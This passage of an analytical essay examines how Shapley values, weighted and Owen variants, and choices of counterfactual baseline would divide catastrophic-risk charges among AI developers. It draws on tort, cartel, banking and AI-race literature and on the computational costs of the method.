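The seller can also have the smallest share. In another of their examples, firms 1 and 2 compete closely with each other and only loosely with firm 3. Firm 3 bears 29.8% of the harm to its own customers, and the others bear 35.1% each, because collusion between firms 1 and 2 would have raised firm 3's price anyway. If all customers of the three firms claim damages, firm 3's Shapley share of the total is about 15%. Splitting the total in proportion to sales would raise that share to 33%, and splitting it in proportion to revenue would raise it to 22%.

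Napel and Welter also simulated six kinds of four-firm market, comparing the Shapley shares with an equal split and five rules based on sales, revenue or profit. No rule was reliably close to the Shapley shares. Division by the cartel's profits did badly in five of the markets but best in the sixth. An AI developer's revenue or computing power is unlikely to be a better guide to its share of a risk, since neither shows whether another company's model could replace the developer's own.

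A firm's Shapley share may leave out relevant facts, such as whether the firm organised the cartel. Napel and Welter suggest using weighted Shapley values for ringleaders.

### Separating causation from misconduct

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, divide damage by both causation and degree of misconduct. Causation determines v, the harm each group of wrongdoers would have done, and misconduct determines each wrongdoer's weight. The weighted Shapley value then breaks v into the same simple pieces as before, but the members of a group split their piece in proportion to their weights instead of equally.

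Ferey and Dehez find this logic in an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors later negligently advised an amputation. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone was responsible for the fall. The amputation required both the fall and the bad advice, and the court held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the hospital trust 75%.

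The bank's total share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's was £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have owed £109,949 and the trust £56,004.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends the same two steps, first dividing the damage by causation as far as possible and then dividing each remaining part by responsibility. Skipping the causal step can make someone pay for more than they caused. If the court had applied its 75% to the whole loss, the trust would have owed £124,465, although its negligence added only £112,008.

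The method needs a source for the weights. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, replace symmetry with an axiom about groups whose members have no effect unless all of them are present. They prove that only weighted Shapley values satisfy their axioms, but the axioms don't determine the weights. A court can take the weights from its findings about fault. An AI regulator would have to decide, for example, how much worse it is to ignore a warning than to miss one.

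### When a heavier weight lowers the charge

Suppose an authority gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1 because A behaved worse. If the 6% risk exists only when both developers are present, there is a single piece to divide, so A bears 4 percentage points and B bears 2, as the authority intended.

If either developer is enough to create the risk, the result is the opposite:

| Piece that needs | Amount | A's share (weight 2) | B's share (weight 1) |
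|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A's heavier weight gives it more of the negative piece, so the developer that behaved worse has half the charge of the other.

The orders of arrival give the same answer. Under the weighted rule, a developer with a larger weight is more likely to arrive late, so A arrives last with probability two thirds. This raises A's share of the risk when it takes both developers to create it, but lowers A's share when either developer alone is enough.

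Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, calls this "an embarrassing fact" and credits the game theorist Guillermo Owen with noticing it in 1968. A heavier weight can lower a charge unless v is supermodular. It always is in cases of successive injury like Mrs Webb's, and often is in cartel damages cases, so the problem rarely arises where legal scholars have used the weights. It can arise for AI developers whose models are substitutes, because v is then not supermodular.

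Kalai and Samet also describe a second family of weighted rules, which they recommend for sharing costs. It reverses the orders, so that developers with heavier weights tend to arrive early. This corrects the charges for redundant developers but creates the same problem for developers who are both necessary:

| Charges of A (weight 2) and B (weight 1) | Either developer is enough | Both are necessary |
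|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted rule | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| Reversed weighted rule | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

With two developers, reversing the orders has the same effect as swapping the weights. Kalai and Samet prove that with three or more, no choice of weights in the standard rule reproduces the reversed rule, unless the weights are all equal.

An authority could use the reversed rule where developers are substitutes and the standard rule where they are all necessary, but some pathways combine the two patterns. For example, the 6% risk requires an essential supplier and either of two substitutes. With equal weights, each substitute's charge is 1 point. If one substitute behaves recklessly and the authority raises its weight from 1 to 10, its charge falls to 0.45 points under both rules.

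Dehez mentions another remedy, in which a heavier weight increases a developer's share of the positive pieces and reduces its share of the negative ones. This guarantees that a developer's charge rises with its weight, but the charge can exceed the total risk. Suppose three redundant developers create a 6% risk, have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and split the negative pieces in inverse proportion to those weights. The worst-behaved developer bears 6.6 percentage points, and the other two each receive a credit of 0.3 points for a risk they did nothing to reduce.

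A safer course is to leave the Shapley charges unweighted and punish misconduct with a separate fine. A regulator can do this because its fines don't have to add up to a fixed total. A court dividing a fixed sum of damages can't easily do so, because the other defendants must pay whatever it takes off one defendant's share.

### Splitting and merging companies

The charges also depend on how many players the assessor counts. Suppose three developers could each create the whole risk alone, so each bears a third of it. If one of them splits into two subsidiaries that can each do the same, there are four such developers, and each bears a quarter. The split company's combined share has risen from a third to a half, although the risk is the same.

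A merger has the opposite effect. If two of four redundant developers merge, their combined share falls from a half to a third. For a 6% risk, their combined charge falls from 3 percentage points to 2, and the other two developers' charges rise from 1.5 points to 2 each.

Splitting can also lower a company's share. If a risk needs both an essential supplier and one other developer, each bears half of it. If the other developer becomes two interchangeable subsidiaries, they are now substitutes, and their combined share is only a third. The result is different again if the subsidiaries are dangerous only together, for example because one holds the model and the other holds the data needed to misuse it:

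| The company's combined share of the risk | Undivided | Two interchangeable subsidiaries | Two subsidiaries that are both necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant alongside two other developers | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Necessary alongside one essential supplier | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Kalai and Samet's work on weights explains the middle column. They show that if a player represents several interchangeable members, the members' combined Shapley value equals the player's value under the reversed rule, with a weight equal to the number of members. Splitting a company into two interchangeable subsidiaries therefore has the same effect on its share as doubling its weight under that rule, and can raise or lower the share for the same reasons.

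A company that understood this could choose a corporate structure to reduce its charge. The same problem arises outside AI and with allocation rules other than the Shapley value. *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) collects results on which rules can and can't prevent such manipulation.

### The Owen value

The usual fix is the Owen value, named after Guillermo Owen. The assessor first puts each developer in exactly one group. The groups then divide the total risk by the Shapley value, as if each were a single player, and the members of each group divide its share. Equivalently, the assessor averages only over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

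If there were three redundant developers and a 6% risk, the divided company would still bear 2 percentage points, or 1 for each subsidiary. Alongside an essential supplier, it would still bear 3 points, or 1.5 for each subsidiary. If only one subsidiary could contribute to the risk, it would bear the group's whole share, because the other would be a null player.

The Owen value keeps most of Shapley's axioms. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) derives it from efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom, symmetry within each group, and a further condition on groups that depend on each other. Symmetry no longer applies to developers in different groups, so an independent redundant developer may bear 2 points while an equally dangerous subsidiary bears 1.

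*Union values for games with coalition structure* (Dietz, 2014) addresses the same problem, that several players may represent one decision-maker, by assigning payoffs only to the groups. This would suit a regulator that sends one bill to a parent company and doesn't care how its subsidiaries share it.

Either approach requires the regulator to decide which parties to group together. Two subsidiaries with the same board are an easy case. A start-up that relies on a larger company for money and computing power is harder to classify, as is an investor with large stakes in two competitors, since the groups can't overlap. Grouping developers affects the charges as much as a real merger would. If two of four independent redundant developers persuaded the regulator to group them, their combined charge would fall by 1 point without a merger.

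Two companies seem best treated as one developer when the same people control the dangerous decision for both. If one board decides whether two subsidiaries release their models, nobody is likely to make the separate choice that a coalition containing only one of them represents. Shared ownership is easier to verify, but using it as the test would sometimes group companies that make their safety decisions independently.

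### Data owners, researchers and the public

Developers aren't the only contributors to their models. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) uses the Shapley value to separate what AI companies contribute to their models, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), from what others contribute, including public training data and some of the algorithms. Mulligan concludes that the companies don't deserve all of their income, that the part they deserve is plausibly small, and that governments should tax AI systems according to their ability.

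Mulligan's argument concerns income, but the same reasoning would sharply reduce the companies' share of the risk. Suppose A and B are redundant and neither could have built its model without public data. If the public counts as a player, it is essential, while A and B can substitute for each other. The Shapley value then assigns 4 percentage points of the 6% risk to the public and 1 point each to A and B, instead of 3 each.

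The result would also depend on how the assessor counted the public. If A were the only developer and the public counted as one player, each would bear 3 points. If the public counted as a million people whose data were all necessary, A would bear about a millionth of the total. If any one person's data were enough, A would bear almost all of it.

People who want to pay data owners have a similar counting problem. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes a proposal by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to estimate fair shares for different kinds of contributors instead of pricing every piece of data. This makes the calculation practical, but someone still has to decide how to divide contributors into kinds.

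People who wrote web pages years before anyone trained a model on them did nothing wrong by writing them, which is a good reason to leave the public out when dividing risk. Profit is different, because someone can deserve part of it for an innocent contribution. Ferey and Dehez's players are the wrongdoers, plus the victim if the victim was also negligent. Napel and Welter likewise exclude firms that stayed out of the cartel, even though those firms' prices affect the damage. Fault therefore helps determine who is a player, even when the players' charges depend only on causation.

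If the public is not a player, the assessor can treat its data as available in every coalition, so A and B again bear 3 points each. Dehez's paper shows that this is equivalent to including the public as a player with zero weight under the standard weighted rule. The public then arrives before all the developers and bears only the risk it would create without them, which is zero.

Researchers are harder to classify. Someone who published a general method for training models is in much the same position as the people who wrote the web pages, but a researcher who published a method for removing safeguards, knowing what it was for, has a weaker claim to be treated as part of the background.

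### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a way to divide catastrophic losses among AI companies without using coalitions. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier companies would together cover the rest. The shortfall could be large. The coronavirus pandemic, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

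Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman takes the idea from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and uses similar formulas to set what banks pay. Suppose a catastrophe causes $900 billion of damage and the responsible company can pay $300 billion. If the three other companies have risk scores of 3, 2 and 1, they would split the remaining $600 billion by paying $300 billion, $200 billion and $100 billion respectively.

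Friedman expects this to give companies a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. It could also make a company less careful, since its competitors would absorb part of its losses. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. Friedman also considers having the others pay before that point, in case the company's collapse would set back safety work or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its assets. Their payments could then be loans to the company.

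The formula has a clear advantage over the Shapley value when a company divides in two. The subsidiaries' revenue and computing power should still sum to roughly the old amounts, so a score proportional to them would leave the combined payment about the same. But such a score doesn't measure whether a company's model is redundant, essential or irrelevant to the catastrophe. A null player, whose model adds nothing to the risk of an engineered pandemic, would still pay for one.

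The proposal also relies on existing liability law to determine which company is responsible in the first place. If an attacker could have used either A's model or B's but used A's, a court might hold only A liable. A would then pay until its money ran out, and B would pay only a share of the remainder.

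## What is assumed about the developers left out

To calculate A's Shapley charge, an assessor needs v({A}), the risk when A counts and B does not. That number is undefined until someone specifies what B is assumed to be doing. B could be assumed never to have existed, to have shut down today, to be still operating but with due care, or to have been replaced by another company.

Each possibility is a different baseline and gives different charges, even though A and B did the same things in every case.

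### Absent or careful

Lando and Schweizer give an example that distinguishes two of these baselines. The law allows firms A and B to emit 10 units of a pollutant each, but A emits 15 and B emits 25. The harm, in money, is the square of total emissions, so their 40 units cause 1,600 of harm.

If firms outside a coalition emit nothing, v({A}) is 15², or 225. If they emit the permitted 10 units, the harm when only A breaks the limit is 25², or 625. Two careful firms would do 400 of harm anyway, so v({A}) is the difference, which happens to be 225 again. The other numbers differ:

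| | Outsiders emit nothing | Outsiders emit the permitted 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with nobody counted | 0 | 400 |
| v({A}) | 225 | 225 |
| v({B}) | 625 | 825 |
| v(N) | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| A's Shapley charge | 600 | 300 |
| B's Shapley charge | 1,000 | 900 |

With this harm function, the first baseline divides the harm in proportion to emissions, so A's share is 37.5% (15 of the 40 units). The second divides it in proportion to excess emissions, so A's share falls to 25% (5 of the 20 excess units). The second baseline also leaves 400 of harm uncharged, which the victims bear.

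The choice of baseline matters most to a firm that obeys the law. If A emitted exactly 10 units and B still emitted 25, A's charge would be 350 under the first baseline and zero under the second. The second baseline assumes that developers left out of a coalition are careful, so a careful firm never changes the harm by joining one, which makes it a null player.

Lando and Schweizer use the careful baseline in their version of the Shapley rule because they study negligence law, under which a careful party owes nothing. They explain the distinction with a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. If a ball flies out higher than ten feet, a proper wall wouldn't have stopped it, but the ball wouldn't have left the ground if nobody had been playing cricket. Nearly all scholars agree that courts compare what happened with careful conduct, so this owner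 would not be liable. But when nobody can establish what would have happened with careful conduct, a court may compare what happened with no activity at all. In the emissions example, the no-activity comparison would raise A's last-in charge from 375 to 975.

An AI regulator that chose the careful baseline would need its own equivalent of the 10-unit allowance, and the charges would depend on it. If the allowance were 5 units, A's charge would rise from 300 to 500 and B's from 900 to 1,000, even though neither firm's emissions had changed. The regulator would also have to add the uncharged risk to the charges when it checked a risk limit. If careful developers would create a 2% risk and the actual developers create 6%, the charges sum to 4 percentage points, which is below a 5% limit even though the total risk exceeds it.

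An absent baseline, which treats the developers left out as absent, suits an authority that thinks developers should answer for building dangerous systems even if they do it carefully. If the authority accepts such development and wants to charge only for misconduct, a careful baseline, which assumes those left out acted carefully, is a better fit.

### Baselines in cartel law and bank regulation

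Dehez and Ferey use an absent baseline for wrongdoers who share liability, while Napel and Welter use a lawful baseline for cartels. Under the lawful baseline, a coalition of one firm has a value of zero, because a firm cannot form a cartel alone.

Napel and Welter also argue that the court has already made part of this choice. To award damages, it must have compared actual prices with those under lawful competition, and the coalition values should be consistent with that comparison. The same consistency would help an AI regulator. If it measured the total risk against a world of careful developers, it couldn't then calculate v({A}) as though B had never existed.

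An AI regulator could also treat a foreign developer outside its jurisdiction as part of the background to every coalition, as Napel and Welter treat firms that stayed out of the cartel. Then v(N) would exclude any risk that the foreign developer would create by itself.

Banks are harder to remove because they owe one another money. In *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) assume that when a bank is removed, banks that had lent to it hold a risk-free asset instead, and banks that had borrowed from it borrow from outside the system. Removing a bank therefore removes all the risk it generates, including the risk that its failure would bring down others.

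One way to exclude a bank is to remove its links to other banks. A popular alternative leaves every bank in operation, stops counting the losses of the excluded banks' customers, and fixes in advance which outcomes count as a crisis. In one simulation of nine banks of equal size, one bank borrows from four others, and the remaining four have no links. When exclusion removes a bank's links, the borrower's charge is 0.90% of the system's size and each lender's is 0.56%. Under the alternative, the charges are 0.64% and 0.66%, so the borrower is charged less than each of the lenders it could bring down.

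The gap is clearest when the central bank only passes loans between other banks and has no dealings with the public. Its charge is 0.22% in the first case and zero in the second. An AI company that sold a dangerous component only to other developers could also be charged nothing if the assessor assumed that every company kept running and counted only the harm done through each one's own products.

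### Companies that stop today

It matters whether an absent company is assumed never to have existed or to have just closed, because some of what AI companies do is irreversible, as in the earlier example of a copied model.

Suppose developers A and B have each created a separate risk of 3 percentage points, and the risks add up. A published its model for anyone to download, while B's runs only on B's own computers. If leaving a developer out means that it never existed, the Shapley value attributes 3 points to each. If it means that the developer stops today, A's risk remains because the downloaded copies are still in circulation, so the Shapley value attributes zero points to A and 3 to B.

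The second answer is useful to an official deciding which company to shut down now. But it is a perverse measure of responsibility, since it assigns A no share of the risk just because what A did cannot be undone.

### Companies that would have entered

The choice of baseline can revive the replaceability argument, even for an assessor who averages over every coalition.

Suppose three redundant developers create a 6% risk, so each one's charge is 2 percentage points. They then show that if none of them had existed, another company would have entered the market and created the same 6% risk. If the assessor includes this in the baseline, the baseline risk is already 6%. The three developers together add nothing to it, so each one's charge is zero.

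The assessor could instead list the entrant as a fourth player. Each of the four redundant developers then bears 1.5 points, and the charges again sum to 6, but one charge falls on a company that did nothing.

Sempere accepts the equivalent result for good deeds. In the bednet example, the British aid department gets $250,000 of credit for nets it never bought. If it could have spent its money on something half as valuable, its credit would rise to $375,000. Sempere also gives the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt, half the credit for its work if another organisation would have taken its place.

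Giving a standby donor extra credit does little harm, but charging a company for catastrophic risk it never created is much harder to defend. The company would have good grounds to challenge the charge in court.

The table applies each option to the three redundant developers. The assumed risk is 1% if all three act carefully, and 4% if all three stop today, because copies of their models are already in circulation.

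| What happens to developers left out | Risk with nobody counted | Risk to divide | Each developer's charge | What the assessor concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never existed and nobody replaces them | 0% | 6 points | 2 | The charges may exceed what the world would have gained from their absence |
| They stop today | 4% | 2 points | 0.67 | Nobody answers for releases that are now irreversible |
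| They act with due care | 1% | 5 points | 1.67 | Nobody answers for the risk that remains under due care |
| An unlisted entrant replaces them | 6% | 0 points | 0 | Nobody answers for anything |
| The entrant is a player | 0% | 6 points | 1.5, plus 1.5 for the entrant | A company answers for something it didn't do |

The weakest basis for setting a charge is the assumption that an unlisted entrant would have created the risk if the three actual developers had not. If the entrant had come first, it could have pointed to those three and owed nothing either, so no one would be charged for the risk, whoever created it. The excuse also becomes stronger as more reckless companies are waiting to enter, which is an odd reason to relieve the ones that acted.

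A government that wants to know whether closing a company will make anyone safer still has to consider replacement. If it also wants replacement to affect the charges, it could assume that any entrant would have acted with due care. If a careful entrant would also have created a 1% risk, the charges in this example are the same 1.67 points as in the third row.

Claims about entrants are rarely certain. If the entrant had only an even chance of appearing, the expected risk with nobody counted is 3%, and each developer's charge is 1 point. Raising the assumed probability of entry lowers all three charges, so the developers share an interest in persuading the assessor that competitors would have entered.

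Several developers may each claim that the same competitor would replace them. Suppose three developers create separate risks of 2 percentage points each, for a total of 6, and a single entrant could fill one vacancy and add 2 points. If one developer left, the entrant would take its place and the total would stay at 6, so each developer can truthfully say that its departure would change nothing. But the entrant can't replace all three. Without them the risk would be 2%, so together they account for 4 points. Each developer's last-in charge is zero, while its Shapley charge is 1.33 points. An unlisted entrant would reduce the whole industry's charge to zero only if it could create as much risk as the industry does.

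### Racing and the conduct of those who remain

A developer's absence can also change how the others behave. If competition encourages risk-taking, as Krueger suggested, an assessor can't find v({A}) by removing A's rivals and assuming A would act as it does now, because A might have been more careful without them.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this effect. Several players develop versions of the same risky technology, and each chooses how much to restrain its own version. Less restraint makes the technology stronger. The technology destroys everyone if any version exceeds an unknown level of strength, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize, and the one with the strongest version is the most likely to win.

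A player that is less reckless than any of its rivals gains by becoming more reckless, because this improves its chance of winning without adding to the danger. In equilibria where nobody randomises, all players are therefore equally reckless. The player that values the prize most sets that level of recklessness, since it has the strongest reason to go further than the others.

When the risk rises in proportion to the strength of the technology, Polborn derives the chance of catastrophe with N players as

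1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

where π is the value of the prize to the keenest player, relative to a loss of 1 from catastrophe, and α measures how much strength matters in the contest. One of Polborn's examples sets π at 0.1 and α at 3. Winning is then worth only a tenth of what catastrophe would cost, and a player twice as strong as its only rival has odds of eight to one.

A lone developer would win whatever it did, so it has no reason to take any risk. The formula gives the rest:

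| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Points added by the latest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.67% | 6.67 |
| 3 | 6.06% | −0.61 |
| 4 | 5.20% | −0.86 |

The risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers. Adding a third makes extra recklessness less likely to win the contest for any one developer, while the loss from catastrophe stays the same. Polborn proves that this pattern holds generally if the developer that most wants the prize values it no more than avoiding catastrophe.

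An assessor might use these figures as coalition risks and treat developers outside a coalition as absent. With two identical developers, the risk exists only because both are there, and each one's Shapley charge would be 3.33 points. With three, each one's Shapley charge would be 2.02 points, but its last-in charge, the change in risk when it joins the other two, would be −0.61 points. Each of the three could correctly claim that its departure would increase the risk, even though there would be no risk if only one of them existed.

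The model can also assign different shares of the risk to developers whose conduct is identical. Suppose A values the prize at 0.1, while B and C value it at 0.05. Because A sets the pace, all three together still create a 6.06% risk, and A with either of the others would create a 6.67% risk. B and C without A would create only a 3.53% risk.

| | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
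| Everyone behaves as they do now | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conduct adjusts to who is present | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the assessor holds conduct fixed, the three developers are redundant and split the risk equally. If the assessor lets conduct adjust, A's share is about twice that of each rival, because its ambition makes the others less careful. B and C might reasonably prefer the second calculation. A might reply that nobody forced them to keep up, and that a competitor's ambition is no better an excuse than a competitor's model.

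These numbers depend on the model's assumptions that restraint only reduces a developer's competitive strength and that one unknown threshold applies to everyone. The model also has more than one equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always one, since no developer gains by holding back when all the others are maximally reckless. The figures above are for the safest equilibrium.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a contrasting result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If that effect dominates, the third developer's contribution to risk could be positive. An assessor's choice of model could therefore determine whether the third developer, when added last, is credited with lowering risk or charged with raising it.

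*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their technology is not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but both race once it is further ahead. The same two developers could therefore have a low coalition risk at one date and a high one later.

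Which developer is missing may also matter. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that removing the leader of a race could make the others less inclined to take risks, an effect that removing the last-placed developer would not have. The experiment used an idealised game, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be among AI companies, but it is a reason to doubt any characteristic function v that holds the remaining developers' conduct fixed.

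### When the grouping of outsiders matters

Outsiders can also affect a coalition through their dealings with one another. The risk from A might depend on whether B and C share their safety research or compete. Game theorists have studied this situation since 1963, when Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced games in which a group's worth depends on how everyone else is organised. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) gives the example of a treaty whose value to its members depends on whether the countries outside it form a union or act separately.

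In this literature, the members of a group work together, unlike the coalitions of developers considered so far, and v(N) is what everyone achieves by cooperating. The theory therefore fits a cartel or a joint venture better than a set of competing AI companies. It is still relevant because it shows what happens to Shapley's theorem when v(S) is no longer a single number.

de Clippel and Serrano give an example with three players, who produce 24 if they all work together. Players 1 and 2 can produce 12 by themselves, players 1 and 3 can produce 13, and players 2 and 3 can produce 14. A player working alone produces nothing, except that player 1 gets 9 for free when players 2 and 3 work together. Player 1's standalone worth is therefore either 0 or 9. Its Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10.5 in the second.

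Such effects make Shapley's null player axiom ambiguous. On a strict reading, the axiom assigns a zero share only to players who never affect anyone, even by moving from one group of outsiders to another. Macho-Stadler and colleagues explain that many rules satisfy the axioms on this reading. On a broader reading, a player also gets a zero share if it adds nothing when it joins a group after standing alone, even if it affects that group in other ways, and only one rule then satisfies the axioms.

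De Clippel and Serrano derive the same rule from Young's idea that players should be paid only for what they contribute. They divide a player's move between groups into two steps. First the player leaves its group and stands alone, and the group's loss is the player's own contribution. Then the player joins another group, and any further change in what the first group is worth is an externality. If payments depend only on the first step, the only efficient and symmetric rule is the one they call the externality-free value, which is the Shapley value calculated as though outsiders were always separate. It gives the three players 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

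They treat this as a reference point because it ignores the externalities that make the problem interesting, and they ask how far a reasonable rule could depart from it. They require that a player's payment not fall if all its contributions, including externalities, rise or stay the same. With efficiency and symmetry, this requirement limits player 1's payment to between 7.5 and 10.5, player 2's to between 6.5 and 8, and player 3's to between 7 and 8.5.

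The width of these ranges depends on how much the externalities differ between players. With three players, player 1 can exceed its externality-free value by at most one sixth of the sum of two differences: its externality minus player 2's, and its externality minus player 3's (counting negative differences as zero). Here each difference is 9, so player 1 can gain at most 18/6 = 3. If every player received 9 for free when the other two worked together, the differences would be zero and the axioms would again allow only the values 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

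Macho-Stadler and colleagues instead give each group the weighted average of its worth under all possible arrangements of the outsiders, and then calculate the Shapley value from these averages. Many sets of weights satisfy the basic axioms. To choose one, they require that two outsiders get the same payment whether they benefit someone else by being together or by being apart. With two outsiders, being together and being separate each have a weight of one half. With three, all being together has a weight of one third, while all being separate and each of the three ways to have a pair and a single player have a weight of one sixth.

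A third approach, from the economist Ben McQuillin, always puts the outsiders together. The three rules give:

| How the rule treats outsiders | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate (externality-free value) | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Averaged with the weights above | 9 | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| All together | 10.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

None of these is clearly best. De Clippel and Serrano criticise the average rule with an example of 101 players, in which player 1 can produce the entire total alone, but only if the other 100 stay separate. The average rule puts so little weight on that arrangement that it gives player 1 almost exactly an equal share, 1/101. The externality-free value gives it 2/101. They think a near-equal share misses how different player 1's position is, though a defender of the average rule could answer that the other 100 are unlikely to all stay separate.

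An AI regulator can't use this theory to settle the earlier choices about baselines, because the theory varies whether B and C are grouped together but always keeps both in the game. Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe a method for removing a player, developed by Dutta, Ehlers and Kar, but even this method calculates a group's worth after the removal from cases in which the removed player is still present, alone or in another group. The method does add a sensible test, that removing B and then C should leave the same game as removing C and then B. But the assessor can't use it to determine whether another developer would have taken B's place.

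## Estimating and computing the coalition risks

After choosing a baseline to define v(S), the assessor still has to estimate the risk of each coalition and average each developer's marginal contributions. A computer can do the averaging almost instantly for any realistic number of AI developers, but estimating the risks is hard even for two.

### How many estimates the formula needs

A group of n developers forms 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions with at least one member, which is 7 coalitions for three developers, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. In general the assessor needs the risk of every coalition, because each risk has some weight in the formula and the charges can't be calculated if one is missing.

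The assessor has fewer coalition risks to estimate when some developers are identical. Suppose five of the ten developers are identical large companies and the other five are identical small ones. A coalition's risk then depends only on how many of each type it contains. It can contain from zero to five of each, so there are 36 cases, including the empty coalition. If all ten developers are identical, the assessor needs only the total risk, which is split equally among them.

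A model of how risks combine reduces the number of estimates needed even further. In the 30/20/10 example, three probabilities were enough to calculate all seven coalition risks because the developers' risks were independent. With twenty independent developers, twenty probabilities would be enough to calculate more than a million coalition risks. The independence assumption replaces all the other estimates, so if it is wrong, nearly all the calculated coalition risks are wrong.

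### Sampling random orders

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the assessor can estimate the charges from a random sample of orders. Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada described a method of this kind in 2009. It works as follows:

1. Put the developers in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Add them to the empty coalition one at a time, and record how much risk each one adds.
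3. Repeat this with many new random orders.
4. Average each developer's recorded contributions.

The contributions in each order sum to v(N), so the estimated charges also sum to the total risk, however few orders the assessor draws.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. Suppose a developer's marginal contributions all lie within a range of width r. After m random orders, the chance that its estimated charge is wrong by more than a fraction ε of that range is at most

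2e^(−2mε²)

To keep the error within 1% of the range with 95% confidence, the assessor sets ε to 0.01 and the whole expression to 0.05, which gives m = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 orders. In the 30/20/10 example, A's contributions lie between 21.6 and 30 points, so 1% of the range is less than 0.1 points. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

The figure of 18,400 is the same for any number of developers, but it applies to only one developer's charge. About 30,000 orders are enough for all ten charges to be this accurate at once, again with 95% confidence.

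Sampling is pointless for ten developers, because the exact calculation needs only 1,023 coalition risks. For twenty developers, the same guarantee would take up to about 670,000 evaluations, not much less than the roughly one million needed for an exact answer. For thirty, it would take about a million instead of more than a billion.

### Hardness results

Exact Shapley values are hard to calculate in general. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that calculating them is #P-complete for weighted voting, in which a coalition wins if its members hold enough votes. This puts the problem among the hardest in #P, a class of counting problems, and no known method solves those in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking whether any one coalition wins is trivial, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions.

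Bienvenu and colleagues face a similar obstacle in their database research, where calculating Shapley values exactly is #P-hard even for some very simple yes-or-no queries. In theory, random sampling approximates the values well and efficiently, but it seems difficult to implement in practice.

These results describe what happens as the number of players grows without limit, so they have little relevance to the three to ten frontier developers that Krueger counted. They would matter more if the assessor also treated thousands of data owners or researchers as players.

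*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies a case closer to AI risk, in which agents act simultaneously and each combination of actions leads to new situations with known probabilities. An agent's responsibility for a bad outcome is its Shapley value. The algorithm goes through the coalitions one at a time and keeps only a running total, so its memory use grows polynomially, although its running time can still grow exponentially. Mu and Najib also define a formal logic for statements about these responsibilities and prove that a computer can check such statements using polynomial memory. Both results are upper limits on the difficulty, so a faster method may exist.

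In one of their examples, two cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside a coalition does its best to prevent the crash. The chance of a crash is then 12% if both cars brake, 60% if only car 1 drives on, 20% if only car 2 does, and 100% if both do. Car 1 is responsible for 64 percentage points and car 2 for 24, which sum to the 88 points of avoidable risk. Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

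The algorithm can compute each coalition's risk quickly because the model contains every possible action and its probability. Nobody has probabilities like the 20% and the 60% for AI developers.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose an assessor overstates v({A, B}) by 6 percentage points in a game with three developers, and every other estimate is correct. A joins when only B is present in one of the six orders, so A's Shapley value rises by 1 point, and B's rises by 1 point for the same reason. C joins after both A and B in two of the six orders and appears to add 6 points too little each time, so its Shapley value falls by 2 points. The three values still sum to the correct total, so adding them up wouldn't reveal the mistake.

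In general, overstating the risk of a coalition raises its members' charges and lowers everyone else's. The amount that moves is the error divided by the number of coalitions of that size. With ten developers and an error of 6 points:

| Members of the coalition with the overstated risk | Coalitions of that size | Points moved from outsiders to members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.13 |
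| 5 | 252 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.6 |

An error in the total risk is different because there are no outsiders. It raises all ten charges by 0.6 points each.

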